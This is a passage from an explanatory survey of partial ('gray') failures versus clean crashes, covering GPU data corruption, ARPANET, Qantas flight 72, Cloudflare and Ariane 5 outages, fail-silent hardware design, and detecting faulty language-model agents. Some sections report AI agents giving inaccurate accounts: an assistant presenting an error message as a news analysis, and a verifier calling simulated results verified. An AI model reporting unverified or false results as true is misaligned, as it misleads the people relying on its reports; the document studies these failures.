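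The faults were permanent but did not show up every time. On one faulty GPU, only one of 50 identical runs of a small training job gave a different result. Another GPU passed every test after a reboot and failed again a month later. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, identified two of eight faulty machines. All eight had passed strict stress tests before they entered service, so the diagnostic tests would presumably do better on unscreened machines.

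A second ByteDance study, *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), analysed 23 defective GPUs. Engineers had found ten of them in offline tests and the other 13 because a training job crashed or behaved so strangely that someone investigated. All of the faults found during training were therefore visible, compared with three of 18 in the study by Lei and colleagues. The results probably differ because these 13 faults were found in jobs that had visibly gone wrong, while Lei and colleagues checked jobs that seemed to be running well.

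Even the visible cases were misleading. In one, a GPU miscounted some data, and a later, working step crashed because the sizes did not match. The error message pointed to that step, so developers suspected a bug there. In another, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state. Six had sudden jumps in error, at different points, and four had none. This suggested faulty hardware, because a software bug would usually cause a jump at the same point each time.

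Wrong calculations still seem to be much rarer than interruptions. Lei and colleagues found one incident of corruption per 1.9 million GPU-hours, whereas Llama 3's training had one interruption per 51,000, making interruptions nearly 40 times as frequent. The companies, hardware and methods differ, so the comparison is rough. At the rate Lei and colleagues found, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one incident of corruption about every eight days.

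### Eight weeks with a personal assistant

*When Errors Become Narratives* is the most detailed record of failures in deployed language-model agents. It covers one small system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner digests and answers through chat apps. Between April and June 2026, the owner documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator remained normal. The incidents went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days.

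The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks, but a person reading the output discovered about 70% of the incidents, for example by noticing that a digest seemed shallow or had never arrived. The tests found almost none, partly because a failure that a test caught immediately would not have counted as an incident. The owner also reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully caught any of them. New checks now block 13 of the 15 from recurring.

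In four incidents, the system turned an internal problem into a believable false report. One began when a job that looks for themes in the owner's notes sent a badly formed request and got back an error, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". A programming mistake put log messages in the same channel as the job's results, so the system stored the error text as a finding. A language model assigned to find patterns in the stored material then wrote an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the owner as a routine digest. The most important repair was to send log messages to a separate channel.

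In another incident, an automatic alert ended up in the chat history. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it was following up on the alert and told the owner to change a security setting. If these jobs had stopped, the owner would have received no digest or no answer, which is easier to notice and less likely to lead to a bad decision.

But many of the other incidents involved missing output. In the 13-hour case, an agent wrote a note in a file whose name had a special meaning to the system. The system then answered every message with a code that the software removes before delivery, so the owner received nothing. In the 60-day case, the operating system blocked backups to an external drive. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. A monitoring program crashed and stayed down for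 seven days because nothing monitored it.

The failure that went unnoticed longest was therefore one in which a component did nothing, rather than sending out false information. A crash is easy to handle only if a person or program expects output and notices when it doesn't come. The false reports were more deceptive, but in this system the length of an incident depended mainly on whether anything could detect it.

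All of this comes from one system with an unusually attentive owner, who classified the incidents with help from Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proportions may not apply elsewhere.

### Agent teams that failed their tasks

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to find where the first error entered and whether any agent caught it. The runs were benchmark tests, mostly questions that required research, rather than real deployments. Claude annotated each run. No person repeated the annotation, but 88 of the runs already had human labels of the decisive mistake, and Claude placed the first error within one step of the label in 59% of those.

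The first error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through a run. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one example, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). The teams responded to some difficulty in 34, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the wrong information, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the trouble. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the mistake was already in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated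 it.

The sample includes only failed runs, so these figures cannot show how often agents recover from errors. If a team had found and fully corrected its error, the run would usually have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The failed runs do show that agents often had the information they needed and did not use it.

Wang and colleagues also found crashes that turned into plausible wrong answers. They searched the records of 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the directing agent and the run stopped with an error. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had given. Human annotators blamed one of the other agents in 21 of these 25 runs, although the crash occurred in the directing agent. This finding comes from a simple text search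 and does not depend on Claude's annotations.

### Why incident collections cannot rank failures

Several of these collections contain no crashes. Gunawi and colleagues asked only for cases of slow hardware, Lou and colleagues discarded complete crashes, and the personal assistant's owner considered obvious crashes routine and wrote no reports on them. If a collection contains many disasters caused by half-working components and none caused by dead ones, that mainly reflects what the researchers were looking for.

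A collection of reports that accepts every kind of failure would still overrepresent gray failures. Suppose a company has 10,000 crashes and 100 gray failures a year. Its software recovers automatically from all but ten of the crashes, and engineers write reports on those ten and on half of the gray failures. Gray failures then make up 50 of the 60 reports, or 83%, even though crashes are a hundred times as common.

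Estimates of total harm based on the reports can also be wrong. If each reported incident causes ten hours of disruption, the gray failures account for 500 hours and the crashes for 100. But if each of the 9,990 automatic recoveries also delays users by three minutes, the crash total rises to about 600 hours. Counting the 50 unreported gray failures could make the gray failure total the larger one again. On these numbers, the average gray failure still does far more harm than the average crash, but the reports are not enough to establish that either, because they leave out nearly all of the mild crashes.

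Some of the bias is in the opposite direction, because failures that nobody notices go unreported, however much damage they do. Without continuous checking, 15 of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues found might never have been recorded. The personal assistant's owner could not include failures that were still unnoticed when the study ended, so the longest-lasting ones may be missing.

A fair comparison of degraded and failed components needs counts of both in the same fleet and a measure of the harm each caused. Published accounts differ on which is more common. Lou and colleagues cite a report by Gupta and Shute that partial failures greatly outnumber total ones in Google's advertising systems, while Gunawi and colleagues hold that hardware stops more often than it slows down. Both may be right, since the first claim is about whole services and the second about individual parts. Alibaba's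 data include slow and failed drives but not the harm each did to customers. Nutanix recorded the outages that slow machines caused, but Panda and colleagues give no comparable figure for machines that failed completely.

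## Single accidents and outages examined closely

Accident reports can show that a chain of events is possible and trace it step by step, but they cannot supply the missing counts, because investigators start work only after something has gone badly wrong. The reports often include enough detail to work out what would have happened if a component had failed completely. In a network collapse in 1980, an airliner accident in 2008 and a cloud outage in 2020, complete failure of the component would probably have done little harm. The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 supports the opposite view, because two guidance units shut down when they should have kept working.

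### The ARPANET collapse of 1980

The ARPANET was the research network from which the internet grew. On 27 October 1980 it was unusable for several hours, although nearly all of its nodes, the small computers that passed packets along, were in working order.

Each node regularly sent out a status message about its own links. The other nodes kept the newest message from each node, forwarded it to their neighbours and used it to map the network and calculate routes.

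Each node numbered its messages from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0, so that new messages could be told from old ones. One number counted as newer than another if it was fewer than 32 steps ahead, counting past 63 to 0 where necessary, so 2 was newer than 62. If two numbers were exactly 32 apart, the higher one counted as newer. This rule works as long as all the messages in the network are recent. But faulty hardware dropped bits from one node's messages, and three versions were in the network at once, numbered 44, 40 and 8. In binary these are 101100, 101000 and 001000, so losing one bit turns 44 into 40, and losing another turns 40 into 8.

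The rule meant to keep out old messages treated message 44 as newer than 40, 8 as newer than 44, and 40 as newer than 8. Whichever version a node held, one of the others could replace it, and the node then forwarded the replacement to its neighbours. The three messages therefore kept circulating, even though the healthy nodes followed their instructions correctly.

According to Motherboard, status messages had the highest priority, so the nodes ignored everything else, including attempts to fix them remotely. Engineers had to restart the nodes by hand. If they restarted only a few, those nodes received the bad messages again from their neighbours.

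If the faulty hardware had stopped working completely, the other nodes would have found routes around it. *Network Layer Protocols With Byzantine Robustness* (Perlman, 1988) explains that traditional routing methods could cope with nodes that stopped, but that some were designed on the assumption that a partly working node would never occur.

Disconnecting the faulty node would have worked only if engineers had done it before its messages spread, because after that healthy nodes were passing them around. With the stalled robots and slow servers, by contrast, the group could recover once it had left the faulty member behind or isolated it. Perlman calls a routing method self-stabilising if the network is sure to recover once its faulty nodes are disconnected. The ARPANET's original method had this property, but its replacement did not.

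Perlman argues that a network does not have to keep working while a node misbehaves, as long as it is self-stabilising and its operators can easily identify the faulty node. They can then disconnect the node and the network will recover, which Perlman considers almost as good in practice as working throughout.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to one of the aircraft's three air data units and explains how its false readings got past the flight computers.

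The units measure airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the aircraft stalls. Two minutes before the dive, unit 1 began to mix brief false values, or spikes, into otherwise correct air data. Units 2 and 3 worked normally throughout the flight.

Unit 1's air data half sent its spikes as valid readings. The inertial half, which tracks the aircraft's orientation and movement, also malfunctioned, but it marked nearly all of its data as invalid, and the flight computers ignore data marked invalid.

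For most measurements, the flight computers used the median of the three units, which removes a single wrong value. Airbus made an exception for angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both can be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong even if the sensor on the left was correct. The computers therefore averaged units 1 and 2, and compared all three only to detect outliers.

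If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the reading stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight. Otherwise, at the end of the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average without comparing it with the third unit. A short spike could therefore start the waiting period without getting the unit rejected, and the computers would then accept a second spike at the end of that period.

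Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with a true angle of 2.3 degrees and a spike of 50.6 degrees. The computers' value was then

(50.6 + 2.3)/2 ≈ 26 degrees

Two automatic protections responded to this false angle and together moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees. For about two seconds the captain's attempts to raise the nose had no effect.

The same check coped with nearly every other kind of fault in unit 1.

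| Angle-of-attack data from unit 1 | Response of the flight computers | Effect on the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as invalid | Ignore it | None |
| Jumps to a very wrong value and stays there | Keep the last good value, then reject the unit | None |
| Drifts steadily away from the true value | Reject the unit once the error is large enough | Very small |
| One short spike | Keep the last good value for 1.2 seconds | None |
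| Two short spikes, with the second present 1.2 seconds after the first began | Accept the second spike | Nose drops |

A larger error could have done less harm. If the average had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to a mode without one of the two protections, and the elevators would have moved less. The etcd cluster likewise worked better when its leader lost most of its packets than when it lost a few.

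The aircraft also had three main flight computers, each with two channels that check each other's calculations. The channels read the air data at slightly different moments, so the spikes led them to different results. The system treated these differences as computer faults and transferred control from one healthy computer to another. But all three computers used the same air data units, and the faulty unit stayed in place. The nose dropped again less than three minutes after the first dive.

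The pilots received stall and overspeed warnings and many other messages, but none before the dives included an instruction to switch off the air data half of unit 1. The ATSB found that switching it off was the only action by the crew that could have prevented the first dive, and that nobody could reasonably have expected them to do so in the two minutes available.

There is good evidence that a dead unit would have been harmless. The same model sometimes has a fault called "dozing", in which it stops sending data, and the ATSB describes that fault as benign. In December 2008 the spikes occurred on another Qantas A330. Airbus had issued a new procedure by then, and the crew switched off the unit's air data half after 28 seconds. The aircraft did not dive, although it might not have dived even if they had left that half on. In 2006, the unit that later failed on flight 72 produced spikes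 for 30 minutes without affecting the flight path.

According to the accident report, the spikes had occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation and had caused one accident of this kind in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. That accident rate was within the certification limit for failures of this severity. These rates do not show whether false data or missing data causes more harm across all aircraft.

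Airbus removed the 1.2-second waiting period and made the computers reject a unit whose angle-of-attack readings keep jumping. The manufacturer improved the self-test so that either half of the unit stops sending data if it has a serious transmission fault.

### Cloudflare's half-working switch

On 2 November 2020, a network switch at the internet company Cloudflare partly failed for six minutes and set off an outage that lasted more than six and a half hours. The network that serves customers' websites was unaffected, but customers had trouble managing their accounts. At times a quarter of requests to the company's programming interface failed, and the dashboard was up to 80 times slower than usual.

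Lianza and Snook explain in *A Byzantine failure in the real world* that each rack of servers had two switches, either of which could carry all the traffic. The faulty switch failed to forward some packets, but it still ran some of the protocols that keep connections open, so the servers kept sending it a share of their traffic. If it had failed completely, its links would have gone down and all the traffic would have moved to the other switch.

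One server in the affected rack, machine 1, belonged to a group of three etcd machines that other systems used for coordination. It communicated with machine 2 through the good switch and with machine 3, the leader, through the faulty one. When machine 1 lost contact with the leader, it repeatedly called elections and voted for itself. Machine 2 could still reach machine 3 and voted for it. No election produced a leader that machine 1 could reach, so the elections continued. The group cannot store new data during an election, so it accepted no writes until the switch recovered. If machine 1 had been dead, the other two would have formed a majority and continued accepting writes.

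The problem then spread to two groups of databases. Each had a primary database, which handled all changes, and replicas that copied it. The primaries were healthy, but the groups could not report this through etcd. The management software therefore promoted a replica to replace each primary, and because of a bug, it then had to rebuild all the other replicas. One group recovered quickly, but the other handled authentication and needed a replica to share the work. Without one, its new primary was overloaded until the first rebuild finished that evening.

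The half-working switch triggered the outage and would clearly have done less harm if it had died, but the outage lasted so long because of a flaw in the response to crashes, which had little to do with partial failure. If the authentication database's primary had crashed, the software would also have promoted a replica, and the same bug would have left the new primary overloaded for hours. Lianza and Snook concede that for at least one database, automatic promotion may do more harm than the failure it is meant to fix, and Cloudflare changed the settings to make promotion slower.

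Cloudflare first described the fault as Byzantine because the machines had conflicting views of which members they could reach. In a postscript, it accepted other engineers' criticism that this was an omission fault, in which messages are lost, and that a group can tolerate such faults without a protocol built for arbitrary behaviour. Lianza and Snook also argue that a simple protocol with a known, rare weakness is often safer than a complex one that engineers find hard to build and debug.

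### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. It had two inertial reference units to measure its orientation and movement, one active and the other ready to take over. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry's report, found that the same software error had shut down both units, even though their hardware was healthy.

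The error occurred in a function that aligns the unit before launch and has no use after liftoff. The earlier Ariane 4 kept it running for about 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence that did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it because the software had worked well on Ariane 4.

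The function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can only hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion failed, about ten seconds before the function would have switched itself off. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and had protected four. They left this one unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they wrongly believed that its value would stay within a safe range.

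The specification required a unit to report any software error, save the details and shut down its processor. This makes sense for a random hardware fault, because the other unit is very unlikely to fail at the same time. But the two units ran the same software on the same flight, so they had the same error. The backup shut down first and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later, leaving the main computer with no working unit to switch to.

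The Lions inquiry board concluded that the mission was bound to fail once both units had stopped. Neither unit could restart in flight, because working out the rocket's orientation again would have been too difficult. The shutdown was therefore harmful in itself. Until then, the fault had affected only a calculation that the rocket didn't need, and the board noted that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

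But when the active unit shut down, it still sent diagnostic information about its failure, and the main computer read part of this as flight data. The data seemed to show that the rocket had turned far off course, so the computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket veered until it was flying at more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

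The failure was both a harmful shutdown and an active fault. The shutdown removed the only sources of guidance, and the diagnostic data determined how the rocket was destroyed. If the active unit had sent nothing, the rocket might have flown for longer, but by the board's reasoning it would still have been lost. The case is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a faulty component does less harm when it stops working completely.

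Testing could have revealed the problem, but the engineers never tested the units with data from Ariane 5's planned path, and their simulations of the whole flight used software models instead of the real units.

### When a faulty sensor should keep sending

The board recommended that no sensor be allowed "to stop sending best effort data". On Qantas flight 72, however, the aircraft would have been safer if the air data unit had stopped sending data.

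The difference is partly due to what else was available. The A330 had two other working units, so it could easily do without the faulty one. Ariane 5 had no other source of guidance, and a rocket that has just lifted off cannot safely stop and wait. In that position, a poor but roughly correct estimate may be better than none.

The location of the fault also matters. On Ariane 5 the error was in a function the rocket did not need, and the guidance data was still usable, whereas on the A330 the fault corrupted the readings themselves. A unit that detects a software error may be unable to distinguish these cases, so requiring it to always keep sending data could be as dangerous as requiring it to always stop.

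Some of the board's other recommendations avoid this choice. The board recommended switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, where possible, confining an error to the task in which it occurs. With errors confined this way, the alignment task would have stopped while the rest of the unit continued to guide the rocket. The A330's units already worked partly this way, because the crew could switch off the air data and inertial halves separately.

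A faulty unit can also keep sending data if it marks the data as unreliable. The inertial half of the A330's unit did this, and the flight computers ignored the marked data because they had other sources. A computer with no other source could use such data cautiously, for example by limiting how sharply it turns the engine nozzles. But a unit can mark its data this way only if it detects its own fault, which the air data half failed to do.

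## Designing components to fall silent when they go wrong

A component that cannot detect its own fault, like the air data unit on Qantas flight 72, keeps sending bad output unless something else stops it. Engineers use a second processor, a timer, a network switch or the receivers themselves to block that output. These methods stop most but not all bad output, and they also silence some healthy components.

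### Paired processors and watchdog timers

Two processors can check each other by each computing an answer from the same input. A comparator passes the answer on only if the two results match. If they differ, the comparator cuts off both processors, because it cannot determine which is wrong, and a second pair takes over. A comparator can also fail, so designers may use two and require both to approve the answer.

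Two pairs need four processors, the same number a Byzantine agreement protocol needs to survive one fault. Two of the four can fail in six combinations. In two of these, both failures fall in the same pair, and the other pair carries on. The protocol gives no guarantee in any of the six. If each processor fails with a small probability q, the two-pair system fails with a probability of about 4q², and the protocol fails with a probability of up to about 6q².

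A comparator that checks two processors against each other would let a wrong answer through if both produced it, as they would if a software bug were present in both. Running a program twice on one processor needs less hardware and catches a brief fault that affects only one run, but a lasting fault can spoil both runs in the same way.

A watchdog timer restarts a machine when its program hangs. The timer counts down, and the program must keep resetting it before it reaches zero. But if the part of the program that resets the timer runs separately from the real work, it can continue while the work is stuck, just as a ZooKeeper server with stuck writes still answered "IMOK". Designers can avoid this by resetting the timer only when a piece of real work finishes, though the timer still won't detect work that finishes with a wrong result.

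### Guardians that make nodes take turns

Some cars and aircraft have no mechanical link between the driver's or pilot's controls and the wheels or wings, so their computers must communicate reliably. *Dependability assessment of by-wire control systems using fault injection*, by Blanc, Bonastre and Gil, describes the Time-Triggered Protocol, a network protocol for such vehicles. Each computer, or node, has its own time window in a repeating round, and the timetable cannot change while the system is running.

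A node that transmits outside its window can drown out healthy nodes. A guardian prevents this by connecting the node to the network only during its window. A local guardian sits beside the node, where a fault such as a power problem can affect both. A central guardian sits in the hub of a star-shaped network, away from the nodes it controls.

The nodes also check one another. Each keeps a list of the nodes it has marked as healthy and includes the list, directly or in coded form, in its messages. After transmitting, a node compares its list with that of the next sender. If the lists differ, it also checks the sender after that. If the two senders' lists match, the node attributes the error to itself. A node in the minority disconnects.

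A faulty node can cause healthy nodes to disconnect by sending a signal that is only slightly wrong. *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz, 2004) gives the example of a brake command that arrives at the edge of the permitted time. The two left brakes accept it and the two right brakes reject it, so the car turns. All four brake controllers are healthy, since each accepts every signal within the specification. But they disagree about whether the sender is working, and those in the minority may disconnect. A central guardian can block the badly timed message for all of them.

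### How silent the components really were

*Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques* (Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues, 2003) measured how often nodes send bad output when faults are injected. The tests used MARS, a prototype that later developed into the time-triggered architecture, which includes the protocol. A node counted as fail-silent if it sent only correct messages, no messages, or messages so clearly damaged that any healthy receiver could discard them.

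Researchers in Gothenburg ran the same program on a test node and a healthy reference node, while a third node compared their messages. The program keeps a ball rolling around a tilting plate. The researchers exposed the test node's main processor to heavy ions from radioactive californium, which flip bits at random places inside the chip. When the node failed, they restarted it and began again.

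With only the hardware and operating-system checks, 2.4% of the errors that made a node fail produced valid-looking messages with wrong content. Adding checksums to the messages reduced that share, and also running each task twice reduced it to 0.5%. These percentages exclude flipped bits that had no effect.

Arlat and colleagues had expected no escapes when each task ran twice, but some occurred. They suspected that the ions sometimes caused a short circuit in the chip that lasted long enough to spoil both runs, so they added a third run with a known correct answer. There were then no escapes. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because the extra run also changed the software in other ways.

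The share that escapes depends on the kind of fault. When Arlat and colleagues forced wrong signals onto chip pins instead, three wrong messages escaped in 3,266 failures, or about 0.1%. Flipping bits in the program's code produced more escapes than any of the physical methods, except when each task ran twice. A single coverage figure for a design can therefore mislead if the real faults differ from those in the tests.

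No node in these tests transmitted out of turn. The circuit that controlled access to the network detected 5.0% of the errors from heavy ions and 11.6% of those from the chip pins, so some nodes would probably have transmitted out of turn without it.

Later tests on the Time-Triggered Protocol, however, showed that one faulty node could endanger a whole cluster. In *Heavy-ion Fault Injection in the Time-triggered Communication Protocol*, Sivencrona, Johannessen and colleagues (2003) exposed one node in clusters of four and five to heavy ions. The resulting faults left healthy nodes with conflicting information. *On the Design and Validation of Fault Containment Regions* (Sivencrona, 2004) reports that some were slightly-out-of-specification faults like the brake command, a type engineers had previously known only from theory.

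These clusters used a shared line. In *Evaluation of Fault Handling of the Time-Triggered Architecture* (2003), Ademaj, Sivencrona and colleagues repeated the heavy-ion and software tests on a star-shaped network whose hubs isolate faulty nodes. The faults that had spread along the shared line no longer spread to any healthy node.

Kopetz combines evidence from several projects into rough ratios.

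| Protection against badly timed messages | Silent failures for each failure that was not silent | Share that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 2% |
| Local guardian | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Central guardian | No escapes observed | 0% |

The ratios are order-of-magnitude figures from different projects, so they aren't a controlled comparison. They are still consistent with Ademaj and colleagues' conclusion that moving the guardian away from the node makes a large difference.

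An escape rate of 0.1% is still too high for the most critical systems. Kopetz assumes that a passing fault silences a node as often as once in 1,000 hours, and he wants the whole system to fail no more than once in a billion hours. At one escape per 1,000 silent failures, a node would send a harmful message about once in a million hours, which is a thousand times too often if any such message could be fatal.

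Meeting the target this way would require no more than one escape in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million trials, even if no escapes occurred. Kopetz mentions millions of fault injections over more than ten years, but they covered several designs and methods. He concludes that a safety-critical design must tolerate any behaviour from a single chip, and that the error detector must be on a different chip.

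Guardians check the timing of a node's transmissions, not whether the data is correct, so designers still need voting or repeated calculation to catch wrong values. *A Network-Agnostic Approach to Enforcing Collision-Free Time-Triggered Communication* (2023) adds that each new type of network needs its own guardian, which is expensive to develop and certify.

### Leases and numbered tokens

Data centres face a similar problem when a machine keeps acting as leader after losing that role. A lease makes a machine leader for a limited time, such as ten seconds, and the leader must renew it before it expires. If the leader loses contact with the coordinator that grants leases, it stops acting as leader when the lease expires, and the coordinator waits until then to appoint a successor. Their clocks must run at nearly the same speed, and the leader should stop slightly early to allow for any difference.

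A lease can still fail if a program pauses after checking it. Suppose the leader checks its lease, finds one second left and then freezes for 15 seconds. When it resumes, it sends the write it had prepared, although another machine has since become leader.

Numbered tokens solve this problem. Each new lease comes with a higher number, and the leader attaches that number to every write. If the old leader has number 33 and the new one has 34, the storage system rejects the old leader's late write because it has already received 34. To make sure of this, the new leader should register its number with the storage system before it reads any data. The old leader may still send writes, but they can no longer damage the stored data.

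Neither method stops a leader that is slow or wrong but still renews its lease, much as ZooKeeper's stuck leader kept sending heartbeats. It would help if the leader could renew its lease only after some real work had succeeded, for the same reason as with a watchdog.

### Removing outliers

A load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, can compare each server's errors and response times with those of the others. It stops using a server that does much worse, waits, and then sends it a few requests to see whether it has recovered. The Nutanix detector used a similar comparison to isolate slow machines.

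A load balancer that removes slow servers needs a cap on how many it may remove. If the servers are using a share u of their capacity and the balancer removes a share x of them, each remaining server has to use u/(1 − x) of its capacity. At 80% load, removing a fifth of the servers leaves the rest full, and removing any more overloads them. Overloaded servers respond slowly, so the balancer might remove them too. The cap therefore has to stay below 1 − u.

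A cap on removals also helps when the servers are not at fault. If they all depend on one database and it slows down, many may look faulty at once, but removing them won't make the database faster. But when more servers are faulty than the cap allows, some faulty ones stay in use.

### How robots detect and isolate a faulty neighbour

Robots in a swarm can also look for a member that behaves differently. O'Keeffe has each simulated robot record its speed, turning rate and power use in samples of five seconds. The robot compares each sample with its own behaviour over the last 50 seconds and with that of the other robots over the same period. In simplified form, the sample's score changes at the rate

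c × (match with own behaviour − 0.24 × sum of matches with the other robots) − 0.3

where c is a constant. The robot counts as faulty if a score rises above 1. If about four other robots match the sample as well as the robot's own behaviour does, the part in brackets is close to zero and the score falls.

This rule works for a fault in one robot but may miss a fault shared by half of a swarm of ten, because the faulty robots match one another. O'Keeffe partly compensates by raising the score of samples that resemble a library of known faults. The comparison needs at least five robots to work reliably. There is also no natural threshold for calling a robot faulty, since every robot is somewhat worn. Setting it too strictly wastes usable robots, while a lenient threshold leaves bad robots in the field too long.

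The swarm must then isolate the faulty robot. In the e-puck trials, a robot with dead motors held the others back because it kept signalling, so switching off its signal would turn it into an ordinary obstacle. *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems* (Timmis, Ismail and colleagues, 2016) reports that even a robot with a failing battery goes through this harmful state. When four e-pucks were run until their wheels stopped, their signalling lights stayed on for another 26 to 30 minutes. A swarm of ten took less than 15 minutes on average to escape one stalled robot, so a robot with a failing battery could hold the swarm back for that entire time.

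Timmis and colleagues use a failed robot's remaining signal for repair instead of switching it off. Nearby robots contain the failed robot and share energy with it, imitating the way immune cells wall off an infection. This requires the failed robot to still be able to signal for help. In simulation, the method allowed the swarm to continue where several simpler remedies had proved inadequate.

Other methods, including two described earlier, leave the faulty robot alone and change how its neighbours respond. Strobel and colleagues' token system detected faulty robots by itself, while Shefi and colleagues had to tell the healthy robots which neighbours to ignore.

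### Carrying the methods over to language-model agents

Ordinary network software already protects agents from damaged data. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, agents never accepted corrupted content when packets were corrupted, presumably because the software detected the damage with checksums and resent the packets. But a valid format did not protect agents from messages with missing evidence, so a useful check has to cover both.

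*Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks on 9,000 tasks in 30 applications. The system uses the user's request to work out what each step should produce and what conditions the result must meet. It checks each result before later steps use it, and also checks combinations of results. In one example, a user wants a family trip for at most $3,000. One agent proposes lodging for $2,880 and transport for $720. Each record is valid, but together they exceed the budget by $600.

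If a failed step already has the inputs it needs, the system runs it again. If not, it adds the missing work, such as a search for cheaper lodging. Either way, it keeps earlier results that passed their checks, whereas a replacement agent in MA-Mesh starts again from the original inputs.

The checks detected 79% of failures, and 88% of their alarms were correct. With checks and repair, the applications completed 84.8% of tasks correctly, compared with 58.0% without them, and used 18% more tokens. These results are good evidence for combining checks with repair, but they do not show how much blocking bad results would help without repair. Intervention can also reduce accuracy, which fell to 48.4% and 50.4% with two of the four rival repair methods in the same tests.

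Researchers have also tested time limits and replacement. In MA-Mesh, these made termination the mildest fault. MARS replaced failed nodes faster by using a shadow node, which did the same work as the active nodes but transmitted nothing until one of them failed. An agent team could do the same, but it would have to pay for an extra agent the whole time.

Letting agents in a team abstain is still mostly a proposal. It could help, because two degraded agents in the earlier five-agent vote did far less harm by staying silent than by backing the same wrong answer. But an agent can abstain only if it detects a problem, and the agents in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* often missed wrong values that looked plausible.

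Re-checking against the environment means looking at the actual file, booking or account instead of trusting an agent's report about it. In that same study, the underlying data stayed correct when a tool returned a wrong value, so checking with a different tool could have revealed the error, while the same faulty tool might have returned another wrong value. Bu and colleagues' inspectors likewise needed access to the original problem.

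After analysing 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues also recommend re-checking beliefs against the environment, having something else read the evidence that the working agent ignored, and settling the terms of the task before work begins. These recommendations are not based on a trial of the remedies.

### The cost of false alarms

Any detector that silences faulty components will also silence some healthy ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are degraded, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones. It removes 9 of the 10 degraded agents and about 50 of the 990 healthy ones, so only about 15% of the agents it removes are degraded.

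Whether this is worthwhile depends on the two kinds of harm. Let p be the chance that a flagged agent is really degraded, H the harm of keeping a degraded agent compared with removing it, and L the loss from removing a healthy one. Removing a flagged agent avoids an expected harm of pH and causes an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Removal therefore pays if

pH > (1 − p)L, or H/L > (1 − p)/p

In the example, keeping a degraded agent must do at least 5.5 times as much harm as losing a healthy one. The next table shows how this threshold changes with the number of degraded agents and with a second test.

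| Degraded agents in 1,000 | Tests an agent must fail | Degraded agents removed | Healthy agents removed | Chance that a removed agent is degraded | Removal pays if H/L is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 0.9 | 50 | 2% | 55.5 |
| 10 | One | 9 | 50 | 15% | 5.5 |
| 100 | One | 90 | 45 | 67% | 0.5 |
| 10 | Two independent | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% | 0.3 |

The rarer degraded agents are, the harder it is to justify removing everything a detector flags. A second test helps a great deal, though it means missing one more degraded agent on average. But the tests must make independent mistakes. A second language model that errs on the same cases as the first adds cost but little information.

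This also limits what Sun and colleagues' results imply for more reliable systems. Without repair, their applications failed on 42% of tasks. If 42% of the cases their detector checked were also faulty, it raised a false alarm in about 8% of healthy cases. In a system where only 1% of cases were faulty, only about 10% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, instead of 88%.

The removal comparison measures H, which can be negative, as it was for the warehouse robots that could not communicate but still delivered items. When H is negative, removal never helps, however certain the diagnosis. L can also grow as removals continue. With plenty of spare capacity, losing one healthy agent has almost no effect, but the fiftieth loss may leave too few agents to do the work, which is another reason to cap removals.

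False alarms do less harm when the response is milder. If the team asks a suspect agent to repeat its answer, L is only the effort of producing one more answer, so the team can set a much lower threshold for acting than it would for permanent removal. Restarting a computer is a similar compromise. Kopetz assumes that passing faults are thousands of times as common as permanent ones, so discarding a node after its first fault would usually waste good hardware. But he suggests that more than half of passing faults may come from chips that are slowly deteriorating. Operators should therefore record which nodes fail repeatedly and replace those.

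### When silence is the wrong aim

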